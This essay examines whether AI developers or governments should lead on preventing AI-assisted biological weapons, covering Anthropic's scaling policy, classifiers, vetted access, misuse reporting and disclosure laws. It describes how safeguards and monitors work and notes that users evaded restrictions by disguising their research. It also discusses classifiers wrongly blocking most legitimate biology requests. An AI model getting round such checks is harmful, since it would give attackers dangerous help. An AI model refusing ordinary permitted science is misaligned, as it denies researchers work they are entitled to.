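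People can support the scheme without agreeing about how dangerous AI will become. Those who expect dangerous models soon can expect the protections soon, while those who think such models are decades away are agreeing to little more than testing. Karnofsky also wanted companies to try out rules that governments could later adopt, and in September 2024 he thought some practices might be ready for regulation in about two years. Until then, he suggested, a company's commitment could include an escape clause for cases where a less careful rival is close to building a more capable model.

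Anthropic adopted the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, built on this principle, in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to develop better classifiers for chemical and biological content, at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish such frameworks.

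The policy did less to bring about collective action. Anthropic had hoped that evidence that a model had crossed a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models came to pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it had no strong evidence that the risk was high. The federal government was slow to act, and some of the protections Anthropic had planned for more capable models looked impossible for a company to achieve alone.

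In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research, as reported in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed when that would be dangerous. Karnofsky, who led the change, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that a pause by one company was never a core goal, and that rigid promises can bind a company to measures that turn out to do little for safety. He concedes that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

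### How well the premises hold up

The least disputed premise is that developers control their models, at least when the models run on the developers' own computers. This premise fails for open-weight models and for models whose parameters have been stolen. Karnofsky's case for working inside a leading company rests on this control. He argues that such a company can develop safeguards cheap enough for rivals to copy, attract staff by acting responsibly so that rivals have to compete on responsibility too, and inform the public about how its models behave.

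Developers see the evidence first, but they can't always tell what it means. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 suggested its models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons. Outsiders could not have known this until the company told them. But Anthropic says its further research, including support for a long laboratory trial, left the size of the risk ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such a trial ends. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) likewise reports that gaps in evaluations and data make it hard to establish a baseline or track change.

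The claim about speed is true of adjustments to existing safeguards. A developer can retune a classifier on its own servers without asking anyone, so it could plausibly make a change within days. Introducing a new safeguard takes far longer. Anthropic activated its stricter protections in May 2025, 20 months after it first adopted the policy. According to Karnofsky, engineers had to build the classifiers into live systems and keep their running costs low, other staff handled complaints about wrongly blocked requests and decided which customers deserved exemptions, and partner companies that offered the models had to run the same protections.

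Voluntary policies also change quickly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. Amodei considers this flexibility an advantage over legislation. He says a fixed list of requirements can end up directing 95% of a company's compliance work to things that matter very little, while missing some of the biggest risks. But the same flexibility also lets a company drop a good rule quickly.

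Money is not a serious obstacle at present. Amodei says the classifiers account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. Karnofsky adds that many of Anthropic's best staff joined because they wanted to work on safety, which gives the company an edge in talent and therefore some room to spend on safety. That room may disappear if competition soon absorbs nearly all of Anthropic's resources, which Karnofsky called a very strong possibility when his interviewer suggested it.

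The last premise, that the danger may come before the rules, rests on AI advancing faster than legislation. Amodei notes that in four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, while Congress can take several years to act on anything. Karnofsky (2024) argued in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that companies should release early versions of their safety practices and improve them over time, because waiting for finished ones might take too long.

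However, AI can advance too fast for companies as well as legislatures. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that if extremely dangerous capabilities arrived within a few years, if-then commitments might not be mature enough to contain them. Fast progress therefore supports the argument for private action only where a private safeguard is ready and a law isn't. Biological classifiers are one such case. Anthropic had them running by May 2025, and nine months later it reported that safety legislation had still made little progress in Washington.

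None of this shows that developers can avert *most* of the risk. In July 2025 Karnofsky said that Anthropic's measures were having "a big, not a small impact" on the risk of chemical and biological misuse, but he gave no figure. By February 2026 he was confident that Anthropic's models would have been easier to misuse without the policy, but unsure whether the result had been worth all the effort.

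### Adding foundations and DNA suppliers

The five premises are about developers, but the conclusion is about all private actors. A wider version of the argument also counts DNA synthesis firms, foundations and other private bodies. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists favoured layers of defence that include model safeguards, synthesis screening, monitoring and outbreak preparation, and noted that much of the relevant innovation happens outside government. A DNA supplier can turn away a suspicious customer regardless of which AI model the customer used, and a foundation can fund protective equipment or early-warning research before there is a market for it.

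This version of the argument can hold even if model safeguards fail. Tyler John, in *AIxBio looks pretty bad*, expects attempts to control access to dangerous capabilities to fail, partly because anyone can use openly released models, and thinks biodefence is most likely to work. If he is right, the most valuable private actor might be a foundation that pays for better defences. Amodei expects less from defence because a disease spreads by itself, whereas people have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment across a whole population, and are rarely fast enough. He thinks preventive safeguards will remain the main protection until technology shifts the balance towards defence.

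Widening the argument also weakens it. A foundation has money and can hire specialists, but it doesn't control a model or see how people misuse it. Much of what it might pay for, such as vaccines and outbreak monitoring, prevents few deaths unless a public health service uses it. The more organisations the argument includes, the less sense it makes to speak of what "private actors" can do, because nobody directs them all. The experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists complained that responsibilities are already fragmented across agencies, jurisdictions and the private sector.

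### Why timing decides the comparison

An invented example shows how much the argument depends on timing. Suppose the risk of a biological catastrophe is one percentage point a year for five years, or about five points in total. Developers' safeguards would cut it by 40% from the first day. A law would cut it by 60%, but only in years four and five. The table shows the effect of each measure alone, and of the law if it took effect sooner.

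| Measure | Years in force | Points averted each year | Total averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' safeguards | 5 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Law that arrives after three years | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Law that arrives after one year | 4 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

The weaker measure averts more risk than the late law because it starts three years earlier. If the law takes effect after one year, the law averts more.

More generally, if the danger lasts *T* years and the law takes effect after *d* years, the safeguards avert 0.4*T* points and the law averts 0.6(*T* − *d*). The law therefore averts more whenever *d* is less than a third of *T*. If the danger lasts five years, the law has to take effect within 20 months to avert more than the safeguards. A law that takes three years averts more if the danger lasts longer than nine years.

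The argument for private actors therefore depends on more than slow legislation. Either the dangerous period must also be short, perhaps because vaccines and other defences eventually catch up, or voluntary safeguards must keep improving until they are as strong as anything a law would require. If the danger is permanent and the safeguards remain 40% effective, even a very late law will eventually avert more of the risk.

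Nobody has measured either percentage, and the example makes private and public action look more separate than they are. A law on AI safeguards would mostly require measures that developers could have adopted voluntarily, so developers would implement most of the safeguards in either case. The law would make those measures compulsory, including for less willing competitors.

### From ability to responsibility

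Even if developers can avert most of the risk, they don't necessarily have the main responsibility for doing so, just as the stronger swimmer on a riverbank isn't necessarily obliged to rescue someone who is drowning. Developers' control of the models is a good reason to give them the work, and their wealth is a reason to make them pay for it, but neither justifies letting them decide how much safety is enough or judge whether they have achieved it.

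Developers see the evidence early, so anyone who checks compliance needs them, but that doesn't make them impartial. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes how Anthropic's old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a high threshold, because crossing one would have triggered very costly protections or even a pause. A proposal from Harvard's Belfer Center would divide responsibility differently, with government defining the safety outcomes and licensed private auditors enforcing them.

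A defender can reply that ability does create a duty when nobody else can act in time. The only bystander able to reach a drowning person can't excuse himself by saying the town should have hired a lifeguard. This is a good reply for the period before a law exists, but it strengthens the developers' obligation without weakening the government's. Neither of the argument's two main contributors uses it to oppose regulation. Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that developers should ultimately face stricter rules than they would set for themselves. Amodei worries that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either companies or governments.

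It is also unclear how much of the benefit of voluntary safeguards would exist if companies did not expect a law. A company that expects one may adopt the likely requirements early, either to be ready for them or to influence them. Karnofsky hoped that if politicians wanted to act, they would treat companies' existing practices as the minimum. If a fifth of the safeguards' effect in the invented example comes from companies expecting a law, 0.4 points of credit move from the companies to the government, and each has 1.6.

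Defenders can point out that Anthropic kept working on its biological safeguards even as American politics turned against regulation. Karnofsky attributes the progress to the embarrassment of missing a public target, and to a written goal that helped many departments work together. This is decent evidence that a safeguard that puts a light burden on one company doesn't depend on the threat of a law. The pledge to pause would have been a much heavier burden, and Anthropic dropped it in the same political climate. Anthropic lists the anti-regulatory mood among its reasons for restructuring the policy, although Karnofsky says his own main reason was to correct design flaws.

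For anyone deciding what to do next, the risk that each further effort would avert matters more than the total. Suppose the safeguards are in place and a law due after three years will remove 60% of the remaining risk. Improving the safeguards from 40% to 45% for all five years would avert another 0.19 points, while bringing the law forward by one year would avert another 0.36. A donor or campaigner should then work on the law, unless hastening it by a year would take almost twice the resources needed to improve the safeguards.

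Karnofsky, citing experience with farm animal welfare, thinks changing the law is usually much harder than persuading companies. When Open Philanthropy began funding work in that area, many campaigners wanted to turn individuals vegan or ban factory farming. The campaigners it funded instead asked grocers and fast-food companies to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs. A handful of protesters was often enough to get a company to agree, whereas many interest groups would have fought over every line of a law. He calls this Open Philanthropy's most successful programme and thinks people should consider a similar approach to AI companies. The approach works only for measures that are cheap for the company, and he accepts that it improves a situation without making it good.

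By his rough estimate, companies kept about half of the cage-free pledges, perhaps more. Keeping half the pledges gives hens roughly half the benefit, but safeguards on AI models are closer to a weakest-link problem, because an attacker can look for the company that didn't keep its promise. Amodei acknowledges that some companies have never installed biological classifiers, that nothing forces the others to keep theirs, and that each of them could save money by removing them. He calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each gains by defecting, and says that no single company's voluntary action can solve it.

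Karnofsky rejects the description of the wider AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks many of the people racing don't believe in the risks or don't mind them, so they are not waiting for a chance to cooperate. An industry agreement could solve a prisoner's dilemma if the companies could check that everyone kept to it, but it would do little about a company that sees no problem to solve. That company would add safeguards only if they cost it almost nothing, or if customers, employees or the law forced it to.

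In the invented example, suppose a careless developer's model catches up with the leaders after two years, and the safeguards' effect falls from 40% to 10%. The safeguards then avert 1.1 points over the five years, slightly less than the 1.2 that the late law averts if it also binds the careless developer.

Defenders reply that careful companies can make safeguards so cheap and reliable that others copy them. Anthropic reports that some companies have already adopted biological classifiers similar to its own. Defenders also argue that careless developers may lag behind. In 2024 Karnofsky expected that the most capable models of the next generation would come from a few companies that had shown interest in if-then commitments. But he also expected any given capability to become cheaper and easier to reproduce, which would bring in more developers and make it less likely that all of them would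 follow the same practices. A lag therefore protects the public only until a careless developer's model can give dangerous help, even if the leaders have moved further ahead by then.

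## Safeguards that developers put on their own models

Before releasing a model, careful developers test it for dangerous biological ability, compare the results with a capability threshold and choose safeguards to match. After the release, they monitor how people use the model and decide what to do about anyone who looks dangerous. A careless developer would have to adopt all of these steps to catch up.

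### Testing a model against a threshold

Outside specialists such as SecureBio and Red Queen Bio often help developers test their models. Jasper Götting, SecureBio's head of AI research, says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* that a jump in hacking ability is easier to detect than a jump in biological ability. Since nobody can safely test the whole path to a weapon, developers have to infer from partial tests whether a model has reached a threshold.

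The first companies to act on such an inference did so as a precaution. In May 2025, Anthropic activated a stricter set of protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for Claude Opus 4. A month later, OpenAI said it expected its next models to reach "High" biological capability, meaning they could meaningfully help novices with basic relevant training (Jackson, 2025, *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Bad Actors Create Bioweapons*). OpenAI first applied the rating that July, to ChatGPT agent, without definite evidence that the model had reached that level. Google DeepMind and xAI, which makes Grok, later gave similar warnings about their own leading models.

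Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company's assessments show Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026, could give a malicious user significant uplift.

Anthropic's current policy has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. For each, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and what it thinks every leading developer should do.

| What the model could do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all developers |
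|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Extend protections of at least that strength to more kinds of request, and share the most worrying possibilities with policymakers | Make a similar argument that also covers well-resourced attackers, probably with much stronger security against theft |

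Anthropic expects to continuously meet its own recommendation for known weapons, but does not guarantee it. It makes no such prediction for new weapons. For those, it recommends security at roughly the fourth of five levels on RAND's scale, but in its own plan it promises only protections as strong as ASL-3. The gap between what it recommends and what it promises is therefore widest for the attackers who already have training and money, whom many biosecurity experts worry about most.

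### Refusals, classifiers and filtered training data

Trained refusal is the least expensive safeguard to run because it needs no extra software when somebody asks a question. During training, the developer shows the model dangerous requests paired with refusals and rewards it for refusing other dangerous requests. But the model that writes the answer must also recognise the danger, even if the user disguises the request.

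A classifier gives the developer a separate check. Anthropic writes a set of rules, called a constitution, describing what the classifier should allow and block. It produces training examples from the rules, trains the classifier on them, and tests whether the classifier catches dangerous requests. In the design Anthropic published in 2025, classifiers check both the user's request and the model's answer. They score the answer as the model writes it, so the system can stop the answer partway through.

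The same design includes slower checks after the conversation. A small, cheap model could scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to a larger model for closer analysis. If a quick scan costs 1% as much as producing the answer and a thorough check costs 50%, checking every conversation thoroughly would raise the total cost by 50%. Scanning them all and thoroughly checking only the most suspicious 5% would raise it by 3.5%.

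Those figures are invented but in the same range as Amodei's estimate that biological classifiers account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. OpenAI has said that safety reasoning of all kinds took as much as 16% of its total computing in some launches. Neither figure includes the staff who write the rules, investigate users and answer complaints.

When a classifier flags a biological request as one that Fable should not handle, the system passes the request to Claude Opus 5, a model with less biological ability. Because the user still gets an answer, though a less capable one, a false alarm is less disruptive, and Anthropic can set the classifier more cautiously than if every alarm ended the conversation.

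A developer can also intervene earlier, by removing dangerous material from the model's training data. Anthropic researchers reported in August 2025 that such filtering had reduced a model's performance on harmful questions while preserving its performance on more benign ones. OpenAI has also filtered the training data for some of its models. Filtering may be harder to undo than trained refusal, which matters most for open-weight models. But a capable model may be able to work out the missing facts from what it does know. The developer also can't easily restore the knowledge for a vaccine researcher, whereas it can relax a classifier for one customer.

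Determined users sometimes get past these safeguards, so developers combine several and keep looking for weaknesses after release. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 lists a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who find flaws, and a rapid-response process for fixing them.

### How often safeguards block legitimate work

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. It says that building a narrower classifier would have delayed general release by weeks or months, and that it preferred to inconvenience biologists rather than make everyone wait. It also argues that harmful and beneficial requests can look alike. Scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

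If dangerous requests are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate classifier blocks will be harmless. Suppose 100 of a million biology requests are dangerous. A classifier that catches 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others would stop 95 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one block in a hundred would be correct. Reducing the rate of wrongful blocks to 0.1% would spare about 9,000 harmless requests, but more than nine in ten blocks would still be mistakes.

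Mowshowitz estimated in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that about 5% of ordinary queries triggered Fable's safeguards at launch. That figure covers the safeguards for hacking and the development of advanced AI models as well as biology. He called the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad, but defended the decision, arguing that without the safeguards Anthropic would not have released the model to the public and users would have had the weaker model for every question instead of one in twenty.

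Anthropic has since narrowed the biological classifier. In the company's tests, an August 2026 update reduced biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85%. Early testing of Fable 5.2 in November found about 40% fewer biology blocks than with Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If Fable 5.1 blocked biology as often as the updated Fable 5 did, about nine blocks remain for every 100 before the August update.

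These percentages measure how much blocking has fallen, not what share of legitimate requests the classifier still blocks or how many dangerous requests it misses. Anthropic says that the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on its predecessor. That is plausible, because most of the early blocks were on material such as laboratory results and schoolwork. But blocks would also fall if the classifier had only become more lenient, so readers need the miss rate to tell whether it improved.

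### Access for verified scientists

Fable still blocks most professional research in fields such as virology, toxicology and molecular design. Developers respond by offering more capable or less restricted models to people whose identity and purpose they have checked. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and that Fable's stronger safeguards allow the company to offer it to everyone. Organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes setting up an access programme for Mythos-class models in partnership with the US government, with the first participants enrolled by August 2026.

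OpenAI lets vetted organisations use its mainline models for biology, and those doing more advanced work can apply for GPT‑Rosalind, a specialised life sciences model. OpenAI opened GPT‑Rosalind to eligible organisations worldwide in September 2026, according to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Google DeepMind also vets users for access to advanced capabilities, The Irish Times reports, and has a team that investigates suspicious activity across its models.

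The terms in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* show part of what vetting involves. An applicant must prove its identity and describe research that fits its institution's mission. It is also asked to confirm that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff, and a named person who oversees access to the programme. It must report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. If someone breaks the terms and a third party sues, the customer must cover OpenAI's liabilities, unless it is a government body that cannot legally agree to do so.

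Under this arrangement, the customer's institution does part of the work and bears much of the cost of failure, while OpenAI sets the standard and can withdraw access whenever it thinks necessary. It makes sense for the institution to do some of the monitoring, because colleagues can see what a scientist does at the bench and OpenAI can't. Amodei makes a similar point that AI developers can build on the protocols drug companies already have for handling dangerous material. The institution's promise to cover liabilities is worth much less, because neither OpenAI nor any university or drug company could pay for a pandemic.

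Vetting is also better at excluding strangers than insiders. The people in the five biological cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 were working scientists, so some might have passed a credential check. Others might have failed, since the cases involved users who had evaded restrictions on where Anthropic offers its models. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that users had also disguised the purpose of their research.

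### After a developer flags a user

A flagged request warrants a closer look but is seldom evidence of a crime. In the invented example above, more than 99% of the people whose requests the classifier blocked had done nothing wrong. OpenAI said in 2025 that it uses AI systems and human reviewers to enforce its rules, suspends accounts, and involves the police when appropriate. Anthropic's investigators look for patterns across conversations, and over one 30-day period they identified about 35 separate research efforts with potentially concerning activity.

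In the five published cases, Anthropic banned the accounts and used what it had learned to improve its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. The company said it could not assert that the scientists meant harm. One had asked for help with a grant application for research on making a virus more transmissible, a kind of work that some governments fund. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries from the public, partly because it was unsure of the scientists' aims.

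Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. None of the biological cases involved Fable or Mythos, which is mildly encouraging, but Fable had been available for only the last few months of that period.

A user banned by one developer may go to another, which won't know about the ban unless the first developer shares the information. Anthropic says it passed intelligence to authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", which leaves the company to decide when to share.

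A company that reports a suspicious user can't decide alone what the police do with the report. It sees only the conversation, and it can't search a laboratory or find out whether intelligence services already know the person. It needs an agency with a designated contact and staff who understand virology, an agreed standard for what to report, and legal permission to hand over customers' data, sometimes to a foreign government. Someone in the agency then has to investigate, and ideally tell the company whether its suspicion was right so that it can improve its classifiers.

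The standard for reporting is hard to set. If the 30 days Anthropic examined were typical, a company that reported every concerning research effort would send the authorities about 420 cases a year, most of them perhaps legitimate. Reporting only cases with clear evidence of intent might have excluded all five of the published cases. Companies also have a commercial reason to avoid reporting, because scientists may avoid a service that reports them to the police for ordinary virology. Governments could make these decisions much easier by specifying what they want reported and protecting companies that report in good faith.

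Anthropic argues that AI providers will increasingly see threats that governments can't. If so, some of the best available evidence will go unused when providers have no channel for reporting it to the authorities.

### When companies grade their own tests

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Both work for a company that may lose sales if it delays a model. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but the review doesn't assess whether the decisions were safe.

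Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Its policy requires a full external review only when a report has major redactions and covers a model that can automate AI research or dramatically accelerate AI progress. A model could therefore cross both biological thresholds without triggering a full external review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, can request a review of any risk report, and the company says it is working towards making such reviews normal practice. GovAI values the reports for their transparency but notes that they rely largely on the company's own account. Government institutes also test some models before release.

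Self-assessment can fail without anyone intending to cheat. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late. More seriously, some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. Omitting them can make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these lapses, but it had found them itself and made its own judgment that the risk from them had been minimal.

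Publishing more would only partly solve this. Anthropic redacted the public version of its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) because the full text contained trade secrets and information that could help attackers. The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to withhold details of any biological safeguard, so an independent check needs a reviewer who can read confidential material, has the relevant expertise, and doesn't depend on the developer for income. Anthropic has adopted similar criteria for its external reviewers, but it chooses them itself, with the trust's approval.

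Outsiders also find it hard to compare companies' safeguards. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published some evidence that their classifiers worked, while Google DeepMind disclosed little beyond its use of filters. xAI made vague claims and published no external assessment. A company that publishes little may still have good safeguards, but customers can't tell, so they have no reason to prefer the safer company.

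Companies can also change the rules they set for themselves. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying in advance which tests would decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, and began asking its staff to argue that the model was still far enough below it. It said fixed tests could miss new risks or indicate danger too early. On 14 May 2025, about a week before activating ASL-3, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that a weakness in the safeguards was more likely than such theft to give many people access to dangerous help.

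Not every revision weakens a policy. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme, and in May 2026 it rewrote the threshold for new weapons to better match the danger it had in mind. Still, a revision deserves extra scrutiny when it comes just before the company would have had to meet the old standard, as the change on insiders did. Anthropic's stated reason for that change may well be sound, but an independent body would have been a more convincing judge of it.

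### If a rival releases without safeguards

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" its protections kept the risk acceptable. The current version divides that promise in two. Anthropic already has ASL-3 protections, and says it will "maintain equally or more robust measures over time" whatever its rivals do. It also makes more ambitious recommendations for the industry, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

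Anthropic's reason for the change is that the total risk depends on every developer. It argues that if one company paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Karnofsky adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions already allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. GovAI thinks being honest about such limits is better than keeping promises a company won't follow, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

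The current policy also allows what Anthropic calls a marginal risk analysis, an argument that its models add relatively little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on this argument, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument is a major factor in the decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must approve the risk report.

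Anthropic promises to delay development in some circumstances, for instance if it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong case that the risk is contained. This promise covers only models that cross the threshold for automating AI research, so biological ability alone would not trigger it. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to do so, though it won't necessarily delay a release.

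In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework under which it may adjust its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

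These conditions are sensible, but they may not stop safeguards from weakening. In the earlier example, four of five equally capable models block 95% of dangerous requests and the fifth blocks 10%. If the four developers relaxed their safeguards to block 50%, an attacker who had already found the fifth model would still get 90% of the help they wanted. Each of the four could truthfully say that it had added little to the help available to that attacker, and that its safeguards were still far stronger than the weakest rival's. But if the fifth developer later strengthened its safeguards to block 95%, the attacker would switch to one of the other models and get 50% of the help, instead of the 5% available if the four had kept their original safeguards.

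## The case for government leadership: testing, licensing and liability

A government could set one minimum standard for all developers, so that careful ones couldn't relax their safeguards to match a careless rival. If the law required all five models in the example to block 95% of dangerous requests, the four careful companies couldn't drop to 50%, and the fifth would have to improve or leave the market. This power to bind every developer is central to the case for government leadership. The case also concerns who pays for a pandemic, how competition affects careful companies, and who may decide how much danger the public accepts.

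### Why the state should lead

A developer would bear only a small part of the cost of a pandemic, so it has too little financial reason to prevent one, even if its managers care a great deal about the people at risk.

Competition discourages managers from acting on their concerns. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei published an essay urging a slower pace of AI development, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Each of them could have slowed his own company unilaterally. In a post quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Amodei said Anthropic has since delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which gives some indication of how long a leading company is willing to wait alone.

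Only a state can make every company in its territory wait. The same month, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chip maker Nvidia signed an accord on AI regulation with President Trump. The accord relies largely on voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), and it doesn't commit companies that didn't sign.

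Even if every AI company signed and kept its commitments, companies would still decide how much risk everyone else bears. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders asking Congress to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards (ARI, 2026).

Governments also know things about biological weapons that they can't share with most companies. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argues that outside testers can't replace government reviews because they lack the security clearances, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

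Under this argument, governments would take on three of the five parts of responsibility: setting the standard, checking compliance and answering for failure. Developers would still build the safeguards and pay for them.

### A proposal for biological models

In *AI and biosecurity*, published in *Science*, Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues (2024) pointed out that society doesn't rely on scientists' voluntary ethical agreements to protect people in medical trials or to contain live Ebola virus. Many developers of biological design tools had recently promised to evaluate their models before release. Bloomfield and colleagues welcomed the promise but thought it would not be enough, because academics feel pressure to publish quickly, model developers often lack expertise in biosecurity, and there is no standard way to assess the risk.

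They proposed that a federal agency arrange independent evaluations of two narrow classes of model before release. The first is models trained on very large quantities of biological data with very large computing resources, for example more than 10²⁶ operations. The second is models trained with less computing power on especially sensitive data that few people can obtain. Evaluators could use harmless pathogens as stand-ins for dangerous ones, and officials would set thresholds in advance. If a model crossed a threshold, the agency could restrict access to it, with a presumption in favour of openness. The rules would apply to both companies and universities, whoever funded the work.

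A US law would have covered much of the field at the time. Bloomfield and colleagues found that 58% of the publications describing such models had a US author, as did 18 of the 20 models trained with the most computing power.

More than two years later, Congress has not passed such a law. The 10²⁶ figure came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Newer proposals still use it, but as a threshold for general-purpose models. The House's FRONTIER Act, for instance, covers only developers that train models above it, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains. Bloomfield and colleagues specifically wanted to include small models trained on sensitive viral data, which would fall below that threshold.

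The nearest successor is Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, introduced with a Republican co-sponsor in November 2026. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before release, and the NSA would check them for abilities that could assist with biological weapons, among other threats. The bill covers "foundation models", a term that usually means general-purpose systems, so many specialised biological tools might still go unreviewed.

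### Laws that require disclosure

Existing laws mostly require developers to disclose what they are doing about severe risks. The table lists the main duties under two American state laws and the European Union's AI Act.

| Law | What it requires | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents | The state's emergency services office receives incident reports; the attorney general enforces | $1 million per violation |
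| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, with incident reports due within 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator; the attorney general enforces | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice for general-purpose models | Assess and reduce severe risks, including help with biological weapons; report on them to the EU's AI Office | The AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

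California's law took effect in January 2026 and New York's will follow in January 2027, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Illinois will go further from 2028 by requiring annual independent audits. The EU's code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their mandatory duties under the AI Act. Developers that don't sign it must show compliance some other way.

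SB 53 lets the state fine a developer for violating its own published safety framework. Previously, a developer could ignore its framework without breaking any law aimed at AI safety. But the developer still writes the framework, and the state cannot punish it for making weak commitments. It may also weaken the framework later if it publishes the change and a justification.

The size of the penalties matters too. Suppose a developer with a turnover of $50 billion could save $100 million a year by quietly switching off its biological classifier. A single $1 million fine in California would barely reduce that saving, whereas the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. The California fine would still bring bad publicity, which may worry a large company more than the money.

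The federal government has resisted state rules like these, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus, across American states and other countries, that developers should implement and publish safety frameworks. That makes disclosure the easiest tool to adopt widely. Disclosure also gives regulators evidence they will need for stricter measures.

### Government testing before release

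By testing models itself, a government can avoid relying only on what companies believe and disclose about them. In the United States, this testing is the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department and the successor to the US AI Safety Institute. Britain has the AI Security Institute. Both examine leading models for dangerous abilities, including in biology, and for weaknesses in safeguards.

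Neither institute can compel a developer to hand over a model or stop a release. They test by agreement, and a company that refuses testing or ignores their findings faces no legal penalty. Developers still have good reasons to cooperate, since they get expert criticism and can tell customers that an outsider has tested the model, but those reasons are weakest for careless developers, whose models most need testing.

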